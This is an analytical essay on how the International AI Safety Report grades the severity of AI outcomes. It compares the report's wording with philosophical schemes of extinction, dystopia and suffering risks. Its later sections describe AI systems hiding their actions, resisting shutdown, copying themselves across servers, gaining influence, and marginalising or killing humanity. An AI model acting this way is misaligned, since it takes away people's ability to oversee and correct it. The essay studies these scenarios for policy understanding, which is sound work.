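# How the International AI Safety Report grades the severity of AI outcomes

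## What the International AI Safety Report is and how it treats risk

The International AI Safety Report is a scientific assessment of what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how people might manage that harm. It was commissioned by governments and is written by independent experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. It is meant for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

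The report has no severity scale like those used for earthquakes and hurricanes. Its experts grade AI outcomes in ordinary words, mainly "severe", though "catastrophic" and "extreme" also appear in the series and in related government papers. The latest edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) ends with a glossary of more than 150 terms, including phishing and metadata, but it has no entries for severity, harm or catastrophe.

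### From Bletchley Park to the 2026 edition

In November 2023 the UK government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a joint statement, the Bletchley Declaration, the attending countries said that particular safety risks arise at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. They also acknowledged wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The same countries agreed to support a report that would give governments a shared scientific understanding of these risks (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Five publications have followed.

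| Publication | Date | Occasion or subject |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| First full edition | January 2025 | AI Action Summit in Paris, February 2025 |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Risk management and technical safeguards |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | AI Impact Summit in India, later that month |

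The Key Updates are short supplements. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly report could not keep up with the field. The first full edition had already run into this problem. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI shared test results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier system on several of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), on what companies were doing about risk, reported that at least 12 companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced models, more than double the number at the start of that year.

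No further edition or Key Update appears to have come out between February and early December 2026. A separate body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs that panel with Maria Ressa, so its report is easy to confuse with the International AI Safety Report. The UN panel's remit is much broader and includes agriculture, education, culture and child safety.

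### What the report covers

General-purpose AI means AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Narrow AI does only one thing or a few very similar things, such as ranking search results or playing chess. Language models are a familiar example of general-purpose AI, but Bengio and colleagues also include image and video generators, systems that steer robots, and "agents" that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They also include models that predict the structure of proteins and other biological molecules, since researchers can adapt these to many other tasks. The report covers only general-purpose AI, so it excludes disasters caused by narrow systems, however large.

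Both full editions sort the risks into three groups. Malicious use is the work of people who set out to do harm with AI. Malfunctions are failures of a system to operate as its developer or user intended, with harm that nobody meant. Systemic risks arise from the wide deployment of AI across society and the economy, rather than directly from what a given model can do. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for models that pose risks of large-scale harm. In EU law the phrase therefore carries a judgement of size, and in the report it carries none.)

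| Group | January 2025 edition | February 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
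| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

After consultation, the 2026 edition cut its list from thirteen risks to eight by covering only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It left several broader concerns to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The 2025 edition had placed biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were already well established, but neither has a section in 2026. The shorter list leans more heavily towards harms that are uncertain and could be very large, which is where readers most need to know what "severe" means.

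The three groups sort risks by cause, not by severity, according to whether somebody intended the harm, a system failed, or the damage came from many people using AI at once. So one group can contain harms of very different severity. Malicious use ranges from a fraudster who imitates a relative's voice to an attacker with a biological weapon. Malfunctions include both a chatbot that invents a legal citation and loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

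### Risk, likelihood and severity

The International AI Safety Report defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The 2025 definition is the same except that it ties the harm to the development, deployment or use of AI. Likelihood, which the report also calls probability, is the chance that an outcome happens. Severity is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. An assessor can be fairly sure of one and have very little idea of the other.

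Some invented figures show why the two need separating. Suppose that one hazard has a 1 in 10 chance each year of killing 100 people, and that another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million. The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them:

- 0.1 × 100 = 10 expected deaths a year
- 0.00001 × 1,000,000 = 10 expected deaths a year

By this arithmetic the two risks are equal, although the second outcome is 10,000 times as severe. The report's definition requires only a "combination", not multiplication, so a government could reasonably give the million deaths extra weight. But multiplying works here only because both harms are measured in deaths. If the second hazard killed nobody but left people permanently unable to control the systems that run their economy and government, someone would have to decide how that loss compares with deaths before there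 was a figure to multiply.

The definitions give little guidance on that comparison. The 2025 edition defines a hazard as anything with the potential to cause harm, and gives loss of life, injury, social disruption and environmental damage as examples of harm. The 2026 edition keeps only loss of life and injury. This may be just an editorial cut, since the list was never complete and the section on the environment was also removed. But the two remaining examples are both bodily harms, and they fit a biological attack much better than mass unemployment or loss of control, which the 2026 edition also covers at length.

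The International AI Safety Report's section on risk management describes the risk matrix, a grid that places each risk according to its likelihood and potential impact, and notes that some AI developers include basic versions in their safety frameworks. The report presents this section as a description of current practice and does not place its own eight risks on such a grid.

The International AI Safety Report also tabulates the tiers that companies use to decide which precautions a new model needs. These come closest to a graded scale, but most of them grade something other than how bad an outcome is. In late 2025, OpenAI's framework had a "High" tier for capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and a "Critical" tier for those that could open unprecedented new ones. The harm is "severe" in both tiers, which differ in how new the pathway is. Anthropic's levels rose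 from no significant catastrophic risk to a substantially increased risk of catastrophic misuse, so they grade how much a model raises the danger. The table doesn't explain what would make an outcome catastrophic. Cohere, a Canadian company, did grade the "likelihood and severity of harm in context", from low to very high, but it combined the two in a single rating.

The word "catastrophic" in that table is Anthropic's. The International AI Safety Report itself uses "severe" or "serious" in its executive summary, introduction and conclusion. It says that some emerging risks are uncertain but could be severe, and that misuse or failure in settings such as healthcare and critical infrastructure could also have severe effects. These sentences apply "severe" to a wide range of outcomes without indicating whether one is worse than another.

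The 2025 edition separates severity from likelihood more clearly in its summary of loss of control. It reports that some experts find loss of control implausible within the next several years, while others find it likely. A further group gives it a modest likelihood but thinks it deserves attention because of its "high potential severity". That last position makes sense only if severity can matter even when an outcome is unlikely. The edition's conclusion is less careful. In one sentence, it gives large-scale unemployment, terrorism with the help of AI, and humanity losing control over AI systems as examples of the worst outcomes. Unemployment takes away people's livelihoods, terrorism kills them, and loss of control could leave them alive without a say in what happens next. The sentence doesn't indicate whether these outcomes are equally bad or what makes each of them so bad.

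According to Bengio and colleagues, the governments at Bletchley started the project so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. To do that, institutions have to compare risks. For example, a ministry with one budget has to decide how much to spend on preventing cyberattacks and how much on preventing loss of control. The 2025 edition lists the difficulty of setting such priorities as one of two central challenges in managing AI risk, and attributes it to uncertainty about both severity and likelihood.

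Part of that uncertainty comes from what the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early, on limited evidence, may entrench ineffective or harmful measures. Those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed, and if AI capabilities advance suddenly in the meantime, it may be too late to prevent the damage.

The UN panel described the same problem in July 2026, according to Xinhua. The problem is worst for the outcomes that people fear most. Solid empirical evidence now exists on harms from AI-generated media and on AI and software vulnerabilities. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the International AI Safety Report has to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. One of these is loss of control, which in the report's judgement the systems of early 2026 were not capable of causing. There is no past case from which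 to measure how severe it would be. Even for most harms that are already happening, the report found little systematic data on severity.

Because evidence is scarce, an assessment that put a number on how bad losing control would be would deserve suspicion. The words for severity can still be precise. An assessor can say that an outcome would kill many people, or that nobody could ever reverse it, without knowing how probable it is or exactly how many would die. It is therefore fair to ask whether "severe", "catastrophic" and "extreme", as used in the report and related official papers, mark different kinds of bad outcome, such as death, permanent loss of human control and lasting suffering, or only larger amounts of harm.

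## Ways in which one catastrophe can be worse than another

Much of the vocabulary for comparing catastrophes comes from philosophy, first from arguments about nuclear war in the 1980s and then from a wider literature, starting in 2002, on threats to humanity's survival. Readers can check official wording against the distinctions in that literature.

### Deaths and the people who come after

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes:

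- peace
- a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people
- a nuclear war that kills everyone

Few people would dispute that a war that kills 99% of people is worse than peace, or that extinction is worse still. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought most people would choose the difference between peace and the war, but he believed the difference between the war and extinction was much greater.

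Counting only deaths supports the majority view that Parfit rejected. In a world of 8 billion people, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone adds another 80 million. If badness were proportional to deaths, going from peace to the 99% war would be 99 times as bad as going from there to extinction. Parfit reversed this ranking because the 80 million survivors could have descendants and rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion more years. Killing the last 1% would therefore also prevent the lives of everyone who would have come later. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham, in a paper on population ethics, quotes one estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse than killing 99%.

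Some philosophers deny that a world is worse because people who could have lived never do. Melinda Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that a world where she doesn't have a third child is "exactly as good as" one where she does, if everything else is equal. If the same is true of whole generations, extinction is worse than a catastrophe with survivors only because of what it does to people who already exist. That still means 80 million more deaths and the end of whatever those people hoped to pass on, but it doesn't make extinction anywhere near a million times worse.

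The two views differ greatly on how bad extinction is, and a death toll doesn't reflect that difference because "more than 7.9 billion dead" is true of both wars.

### Bostrom's grid and his four classes

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it affects), its intensity (how badly it affects each of them) and its probability. Scope and intensity form a grid with six boxes, and he put an example in five of them.

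| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Stolen car | Death |

The two columns of Bostrom's grid, "endurable" and "terminal", differ in whether the victims can recover. Bostrom counted a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable for humanity because humanity could eventually recover. He still called both "extremely horrible" and noted that they could be terminal for the groups they persecuted. The terminal column includes death, but also irreversible harm that leaves survivors with little chance of the sort of life they aspire to. For one person that could mean permanent brain injury or a lifetime in prison, and for a people it could mean permanent enslavement.

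His definition of existential risk follows from the top right-hand box, and covers any risk that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Later versions of the grid made the time dimension explicit. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) discusses a 2008 version in which the scope of an existential risk extends to every generation that could come to exist.

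The 2002 paper divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom gave four classes with plainer names. He defined them in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
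- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there, for example because civilisation collapses and nobody rebuilds it.
- **Flawed realisation:** humanity gets there, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Badly designed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, appears in two of the 2002 classes. In one of the bangs, people ask a superintelligent system to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In one of the shrieks, a system with faulty goals takes over, and the resulting world contains only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. The two cases have much the same cause but very different outcomes. The International AI Safety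 Report sorts risks by cause, so it does not record this difference.

Technological maturity is a demanding standard, under which some futures that many people would consider fairly good are existential catastrophes. A peaceful society that stayed at today's level of technology until the Sun made the Earth uninhabitable would count as permanent stagnation, and so belong in the same category as extinction.

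### Ord's three classes

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He sorted these catastrophes by their permanent outcome: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse in which humans survive without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

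The two schemes can classify the same outcome differently. Bostrom's examples of stagnation include a world government that uses surveillance to suppress all opposition and permanently stops technological progress. Ord's scheme would call that a dystopia, since civilisation survives. The difference matters for AI because many of the outcomes people fear from it would leave cities, factories and power grids working, perhaps better than before. The harm would come from who controlled them and what they were used for.

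According to a summary on the EA Forum, an effective altruism discussion site, Ord also divided dystopias by who wants them. Nobody living under an undesired dystopia wants it, some people under an enforced one do, and most or all people under a desired one do. An arms race that nobody can risk leaving could produce the undesired kind, and a small ruling group could produce the enforced kind. Surveys of people in a desired dystopia would show contentment, so an assessor could call it a catastrophe only by appealing to some standard other than what its inhabitants say they want.

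### Suffering outcomes

Ord's dystopias have "little or no value", but a future could also have negative value. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor objected that Bostrom's definition groups events that lead to vast suffering with events that lead to extinction, although many people would consider extinction the lesser evil. They proposed a separate category of suffering risks, or s-risks, defined as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". By "significant" they meant significant relative to the future suffering that people can expect and might influence.

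Kaj Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, used a fixed threshold instead, defining an s-risk as one that would bring about severe suffering vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. They began by noting that many people believe some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most of the severely ill hospital patients who responded judged it worse than death to be incontinent, to depend on a feeding tube or to be unable to get out of bed. (The patients were imagining these conditions, and people who have lived with them might answer differently.) Sotala and Gloor reasoned that if a person can suffer a fate worse than death, so can a civilisation. They added a third column, "hellish", to Bostrom's grid, with extended torture followed by death as the personal example and a "global hellscape" as the worldwide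 one. They noted that Bostrom's 2013 chart included the word but listed no concrete outcome under it.

They then distinguished three types of outcome. A simple way to compare these is to add up lives, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and a life that never begins as 0.

- In a **net suffering outcome**, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time. If 10 billion people are alive and 6 billion of them are mostly unhappy, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 billion, which is worse on this scale than nobody existing.
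- In a **pan-generational net suffering outcome**, the total stays negative even when it includes everyone who will ever live, so later generations never make up the deficit.
- In an **astronomical suffering outcome**, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that this fraction's suffering exceeds all that has occurred in the Earth's history.

The sum ignores how intense the happiness or suffering is. Its purpose is to show that survival can score below extinction.

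Suffering outcomes can occur whether or not humanity survives. A tyranny with advanced technology could keep its prisoners alive indefinitely to torture them. Humanity could also mostly flourish while many other beings suffer. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals, to which some event adds 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That is one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy ones, or less than one person in today's population. They class the event as an s-risk but not an existential risk, because it barely affects humanity's prospects. Humanity could also die out and leave behind AI systems that create suffering. If extinction happens without creating such suffering, all suffering ends with the last humans and animals.

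An AI system could cause suffering without anyone intending it. Pain guides behaviour in animals, and may have evolved because it was a simple way to do this. Sotala and Gloor suggest that a superintelligent system might make its worker robots or software agents capable of pain for the same reason, if that were the most efficient design and its goals gave it no reason not to. It might also study human psychology by running simulations of people detailed enough to be conscious, then delete them afterwards, which Bostrom called "mind crime". Both possibilities depend on whether software can suffer, which nobody knows. The simpler the processes that can suffer, the more likely it is that a system indifferent to suffering would create them in great numbers by accident.

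Farmers already keep animals in conditions that maximise output, and Sotala and Gloor cite a figure of 68 billion animals slaughtered for food in 2012. The Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, describes factory farming as structurally similar to an s-risk (suffering risk), though smaller in scale. *Avoiding the Worst*, Tobias Baumann's short 2022 introduction to the subject, distinguishes three kinds of s-risk, according to Mat Rozas's review of the book. An incidental s-risk is a side effect of something that benefits somebody else, which is the pattern in factory farming. An agential s-risk involves an agent who wants the suffering, such as a sadistic dictator. A natural s-risk arises without anyone's intervention, as the suffering of wild animals does. Baumann counts humans, animals and artificial beings as possible victims.

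Writers on suffering outcomes disagree about whether to count them as existential risks. Althaus and Gloor want to keep the two separate. Max Daniel, in a talk that the Center on Long-Term Risk published as *S-risks* (2017), treated suffering outcomes as a class of existential risk and, with some qualification, as the worst class. An official paper that mentioned "existential risk" would therefore already have covered suffering on Daniel's usage, but not on Althaus and Gloor's.

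### Five questions to ask of any outcome

These schemes use different names and boundaries, but the distinctions behind them come down to five questions:

1. How many people die?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. Who decides what happens afterwards?
4. How do the survivors fare?
5. Whose welfare counts?

The table applies them to four invented outcomes.

| Question | War kills 99%; civilisation recovers | Human extinction | AI systems rule permanently over comfortable people | Humans prosper by using digital minds that suffer |
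|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 99% of people | Everyone | Perhaps none | Perhaps none |
| Can anyone undo it? | Society recovers; the dead do not | No | No | Possibly |
| Who decides? | The survivors | No human | AI systems | Humans |
| How do survivors fare? | Badly, perhaps for generations | There are none | Well | Well |
| Whose welfare counts? | Changes little | Matters if animals or digital minds remain | Matters if the AI systems have welfare | Settles whether this is a catastrophe |

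If deaths were the only measure, the two right-hand outcomes would count as harmless. Ranking by permanence alone would put the outcome in which AI systems rule over comfortable people next to extinction, and the war would be the mildest of the three.

Whether an outcome can be undone also affects how governments can prepare for it. Societies learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters by suffering them and then changing the rules. Bostrom pointed out that this method fails for an existential catastrophe because nobody gets a second attempt. Reversibility comes in degrees, though. A country might regain control of an automated power grid in a week, or only by shutting down its economy for a year.

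Losing power and suffering are separate harms, though they are easily confused because people who lose power usually suffer for it. In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, the citizens are drugged and content but have no say in their government. Bostrom used the novel as an example of humanity's potential being permanently thwarted, while Rozas cites it to show that a dystopia need not involve astronomical suffering. Both uses are correct, since one concerns lost potential and the other concerns suffering. The International AI Safety Report's phrase "marginalisation or extinction" also combines different kinds of harm, in this case loss of power and death.

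During the Cold War, people argued over whether it was better to be "red than dead", meaning to live under communist rule than to die in a nuclear war. Jeff McMahan (1986) thought this comparison too narrow to support an argument against nuclear deterrence, because it left out people in other countries and, perhaps most importantly, the war's effects on future generations. One reason to prefer foreign rule to death is that the population's grandchildren can overthrow it. That reason is weaker if the rulers are AI systems that nobody could ever remove.

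Two assessors could agree on every fact about the digital minds in the right-hand column and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong, because they hold different values about whose welfare counts. Definitions framed around "humanity" don't settle whose welfare counts, but Ord didn't intend his to exclude other beings. A forum essay on his terms, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes him as allowing for the value of the environment and other animals.

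### Objections to these distinctions

Definitions that rely on "potential" are vague. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, another forum essay, asks how much potential humanity would have to lose, and whether the loss has to happen in one event. A decline spread over two centuries might never look catastrophic to anyone living through it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) writes that it is "not completely clear what this notion amounts to". She asks, among other things, whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probability.

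Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets one worth nothing. A war then cuts that chance to 1%. Humanity's potential is still 100 if it means the value of the best possible future, but the expected value has fallen from 50 to 1. Greaves also asks whether to judge an event by how things turn out or by the prospects it left at the time. If humanity still reached the good future after this war, only the judgement based on prospects would call the war an existential catastrophe.

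The vagueness of "potential" matters most for outcomes in the middle of the range, since extinction clearly qualifies as an existential catastrophe. An assessor can avoid the word by asking whether anyone could undo an outcome and who would be in charge. But many outcomes may fall in the middle. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the assumption that likely futures are either extremely good or comparatively worthless, and argues that events short of an existential catastrophe can have effects on astronomical timescales. If so, a label reserved for near-total loss would not cover a permanent loss of, say, a third of the future's value.

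Specialists also blur the terms. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review article, acknowledges that existential risk includes irrecoverable collapse and some dystopian scenarios. It then limits its discussion to extinction and uses the two terms interchangeably. That is reasonable in an article about extinction, but a policymaker who did the same would overlook the outcomes in which people survive.

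A deeper objection is that the classes depend on contested values. Bostrom conceded this about shrieks: "Unless we know what is 'desirable', we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks." In his example, if a desirable future must include most of the people now alive, then a smooth transition to a far better world in 80 years would count as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would have died by then. Even counting extinction as a disaster assumes that existing is no worse than not existing, an assumption Bostrom stated openly. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of research on existential risk, calls for such judgements to be made more democratically, which would at least prevent a small group of philosophers from making them for everyone else.

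Sotala and Gloor have a partial reply. They went through several moral theories and found that nearly all of them gave some reason to avoid suffering outcomes. The theories disagree about trade-offs. A classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept an astronomical amount of suffering if there were no other way to get even more happiness. Someone who believes that no amount of happiness can outweigh torture would refuse. Yet both could agree that the outcome contains torture and that extinction does not. The objection is therefore a serious problem for ranking catastrophes, but much less of one for describing them.

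Well-being is hard to measure even in people alive today. Sotala and Gloor mention research in which slum-dwellers reported more satisfaction with their lives than outsiders might expect, but people can judge their lives favourably while feeling bad much of the time. Adding up suffering across a population creates another problem. Rozas imagines an enormous population spread through space, whose lives are wonderful apart from a few minutes of very mild discomfort. The total discomfort is astronomical, so this happy future is a serious s-risk by Baumann's definition. Sotala and Gloor's definition avoids this particular case by requiring the suffering to be severe. Rozas suggests looking at average well-being instead of the total, or at the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but admits that each alternative has unpalatable implications.

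Rozas also raises the problem of fanaticism, in which a tiny probability of something vast enough would override every ordinary concern. For example, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁵ beings suffering amounts to 10 trillion expected victims, more than a thousand times the number of people alive. Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at no less than 1 in 1,000, which makes the problem less acute for him but doesn't remove it. Rozas's answer is to work on smaller, more likely suffering risks. The objection applies to setting priorities by multiplying probability by severity, and it gives an assessor no reason to leave suffering out of a description of what could happen.

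## What the report says loss of control could lead to

In both full editions of the International AI Safety Report, the worst outcome in the section on loss of control is "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". Both editions attribute belief in such outcomes to "some experts". The term "marginalisation" needs explaining because it is the only word in these sections for a future in which humanity loses control and survives.

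### What counts as losing control

The 2025 edition defines control of an AI system as the ability to oversee it, and to change or stop what it is doing when it behaves in unwanted ways. Loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

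Both definitions are about control over AI systems, which is much narrower than control over humanity's future. If a model copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and ran small frauds that nobody managed to stop, that would fit the 2025 definition, even though life would barely change for nearly everyone. The definition therefore implies very little about how severe an outcome would be, and both editions state that loss of control scenarios vary in severity.

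The report's definitions of loss of control include a test of reversibility. The 2025 test depended on what people knew. For example, a government might see no path to regaining control in March and find one in June. The 2026 test is better because it depends on how hard recovery is, but it groups outcomes where recovery is extremely difficult, which Bostrom would class as endurable, with outcomes where it is impossible, which he would class as terminal.

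The interim report of May 2024 defined loss of control more loosely, as society no longer being able to "meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. It added that a lack of control is "not intrinsically harmful" but makes various harms much more likely. That is hard to dispute when the loss of control involves a single chatbot, but it is controversial when humanity as a whole loses control, because it implies that the loss matters only for what follows, such as deaths or economic damage. People who regard permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe in its own right would reply that humanity has lost something of great value even if the AI systems in charge treat everyone well. Neither full edition repeats the interim report's sentence in its section on loss of control, and neither takes the opposite view.

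### Active and passive loss of control

The 2025 edition distinguishes two ways of losing control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. Somebody may have designed or instructed them to do this, or it may be an unintended result of their training.

In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that don't resist control but are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. The 2025 edition bases this concern partly on research into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendations complacently. It adds that competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they would like.

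The 2025 edition cites Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, for one version of the passive scenario. Their paper classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is accountable for them, and it includes a story about a "production web":

1. Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their businesses. Managers find that it can do almost all of their own work.
2. Fully automated companies become faster and cheaper than their rivals. Companies that insist on keeping human workers fall behind, and most either automate or close.
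3. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing trade mainly with one another. Together they can keep going with no input from anyone else.
4. Auditors can't follow what the companies are doing, and board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just appeasing them.
5. Everyone eventually agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human well-being. By then people depend on them for basic needs and can't stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out.

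In the story's best ending, people shut the web down and then endure decades of economic dislocation and deprivation, and possibly famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the automated companies, or die out before they can organise a defence.

Early in the story, average quality of life rises in almost every country, and some workers receive enough severance pay to retire on. An assessor who measured severity only by how people were faring would record the best figures in the years when people were giving up control, and would detect the harm only after it had become very hard to reverse.

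Critch and Russell also give a real example of automated systems causing harm that nobody in particular was responsible for. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion in minutes. People reversed the damage, but Critch and Russell warn that this may not always be possible as AI becomes more powerful and widespread.

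In its section on loss of control, the 2025 edition describes passive scenarios briefly and then concentrates on active ones, which it says had received more attention from researchers. It lists the "particularly limited study" of passive scenarios among the main gaps in the evidence.

### The 2025 passage on consequences

Most of the 2025 section is about whether AI systems could undermine human control and whether they would. A single paragraph covers what would happen afterwards, and it gives reasons for both alarm and doubt.

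The first reason for alarm is a comparison with other species. Some researchers argue that a severe enough loss of control could marginalise or wipe out humanity, much as human control over the environment has threatened other species. But human control has affected other species in many ways. People helped to wipe out the dodo. Gorillas survive in small numbers, in forests and zoos whose future depends on human decisions. Chickens are far more numerous than they would be without people, but most live in conditions nobody would choose. Many pet dogs have comfortable lives but no power. The edition's comparison leaves out the chickens and the dogs, because "threatened" describes only the danger of extinction. For humanity, their positions would correspond to a suffering outcome and comfortable disempowerment, respectively.

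The paragraph also cites a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit organisation, which several hundred AI researchers and developers signed in 2023. The 2025 edition quotes it as "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". This omits the rest of the sentence, which places the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that governments already know. The interim report quoted the same words and noted that the statement doesn't explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 edition drops that caveat and says that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. Both descriptions may be true. The statement is evidence only that many experts take extinction seriously. It doesn't mention marginalisation or explain how losing control would lead to either outcome.

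The 2025 edition also says that loss of control "would not necessarily be catastrophic". It gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. The interim report made the same comparison, and both editions cite a 1989 article about the Internet Worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988.

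The comparison with computer viruses shows that a loss of control can be irreversible and still fairly mild. Nobody can delete every copy of an old computer virus, but the harm it does is limited. The example doesn't show that a loss of control over advanced AI would also be mild. A traditional virus follows fixed instructions, so defenders can block it once they understand how it works, but an AI system that could plan might study the defence and find a way around it.

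In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, later published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of software to make the opposite point. They cited computer worms as evidence that controlling software is an old and unsolved problem, and warned that future AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers as worms do. Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the first two names on the 2025 edition, both worked on this paper. The two arguments are compatible, since software can be impossible to eradicate and still do little harm. Neither argument establishes how much harm an uncontrolled AI system would do, because that would depend on what the system was able to do.

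The 2025 edition also acknowledges that researchers have described the pathways from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". The *Science* paper it cites here is an example. Bengio and colleagues describe in some detail how AI systems could gain influence by winning people's trust, acquiring money, forming alliances, and exploiting flaws in the software behind banks, supply chains and armed forces. They say much less about what could happen once humans have irreversibly lost control. In two sentences, they write that cybercrime, social manipulation and other harms could escalate rapidly, and that this could culminate in a large-scale loss of life and of the biosphere, and in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

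### What "marginalisation" means

The 2025 section on loss of control uses the word "marginalisation" four times, each time next to "extinction". The edition does not define the word, which appears in neither its glossary nor the section's list of key definitions.

Most policymakers will know the word "marginalisation" from discussions of inequality. The interim report's section on bias uses it in this sense when it mentions "marginalised groups such as indigenous communities". Members of a marginalised group are alive but have little influence over their society, and many also face poverty and discrimination. The marginalisation of humanity presumably means that people would survive but have little influence over what happened. The report does not say whether they would also be poor or badly treated.

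The works that the 2025 edition cites for "marginalisation or extinction" only slightly clarify the phrase. It already appears in the *Science* paper by Bengio and colleagues, which doesn't define it in its main text either. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell write instead of all humanity becoming "disempowered", and their six categories are based on accountability, not outcome. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that *TASRA* doesn't explicitly consider omnicide, the killing of all humans. Extinction is one possible ending of *TASRA*'s production web story, but it doesn't have its own category.

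The remaining work is a philosophical argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It does define permanent disempowerment, as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Extinction is one form of disempowerment under this definition, whereas the report's phrase presents marginalisation and extinction as alternatives. The other form resembles the position of chimpanzees, whose survival and living conditions depend on human goals that take no account of what chimpanzees want.

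By the same argument, extinction is the most likely outcome of loss of control. An AI system with goals that conflict with human interests would have reason to take resources that people need to live, and killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent interference. If it didn't depend on human labour, it would have little reason to keep people alive. If this reasoning is correct, marginalisation might be only a short stage on the way to extinction. But the reasoning assumes that the system pursues its own goals at humanity's expense, so it is less persuasive for passive scenarios, in which people hand decisions to systems that were built to serve them and may still do so, at least in part.

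*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey that the 2025 edition cites, used a similar pair of outcomes when it asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording is more exact than the report's because it requires the disempowerment to be permanent and about as bad as extinction. But the answers don't show which outcome the researchers had in mind. A researcher worried about AI killing everyone and another worried about it ruling over everyone might both answer 10%. A researcher who expects people to live comfortably under AI rule would first have to decide whether that is as severe as extinction.

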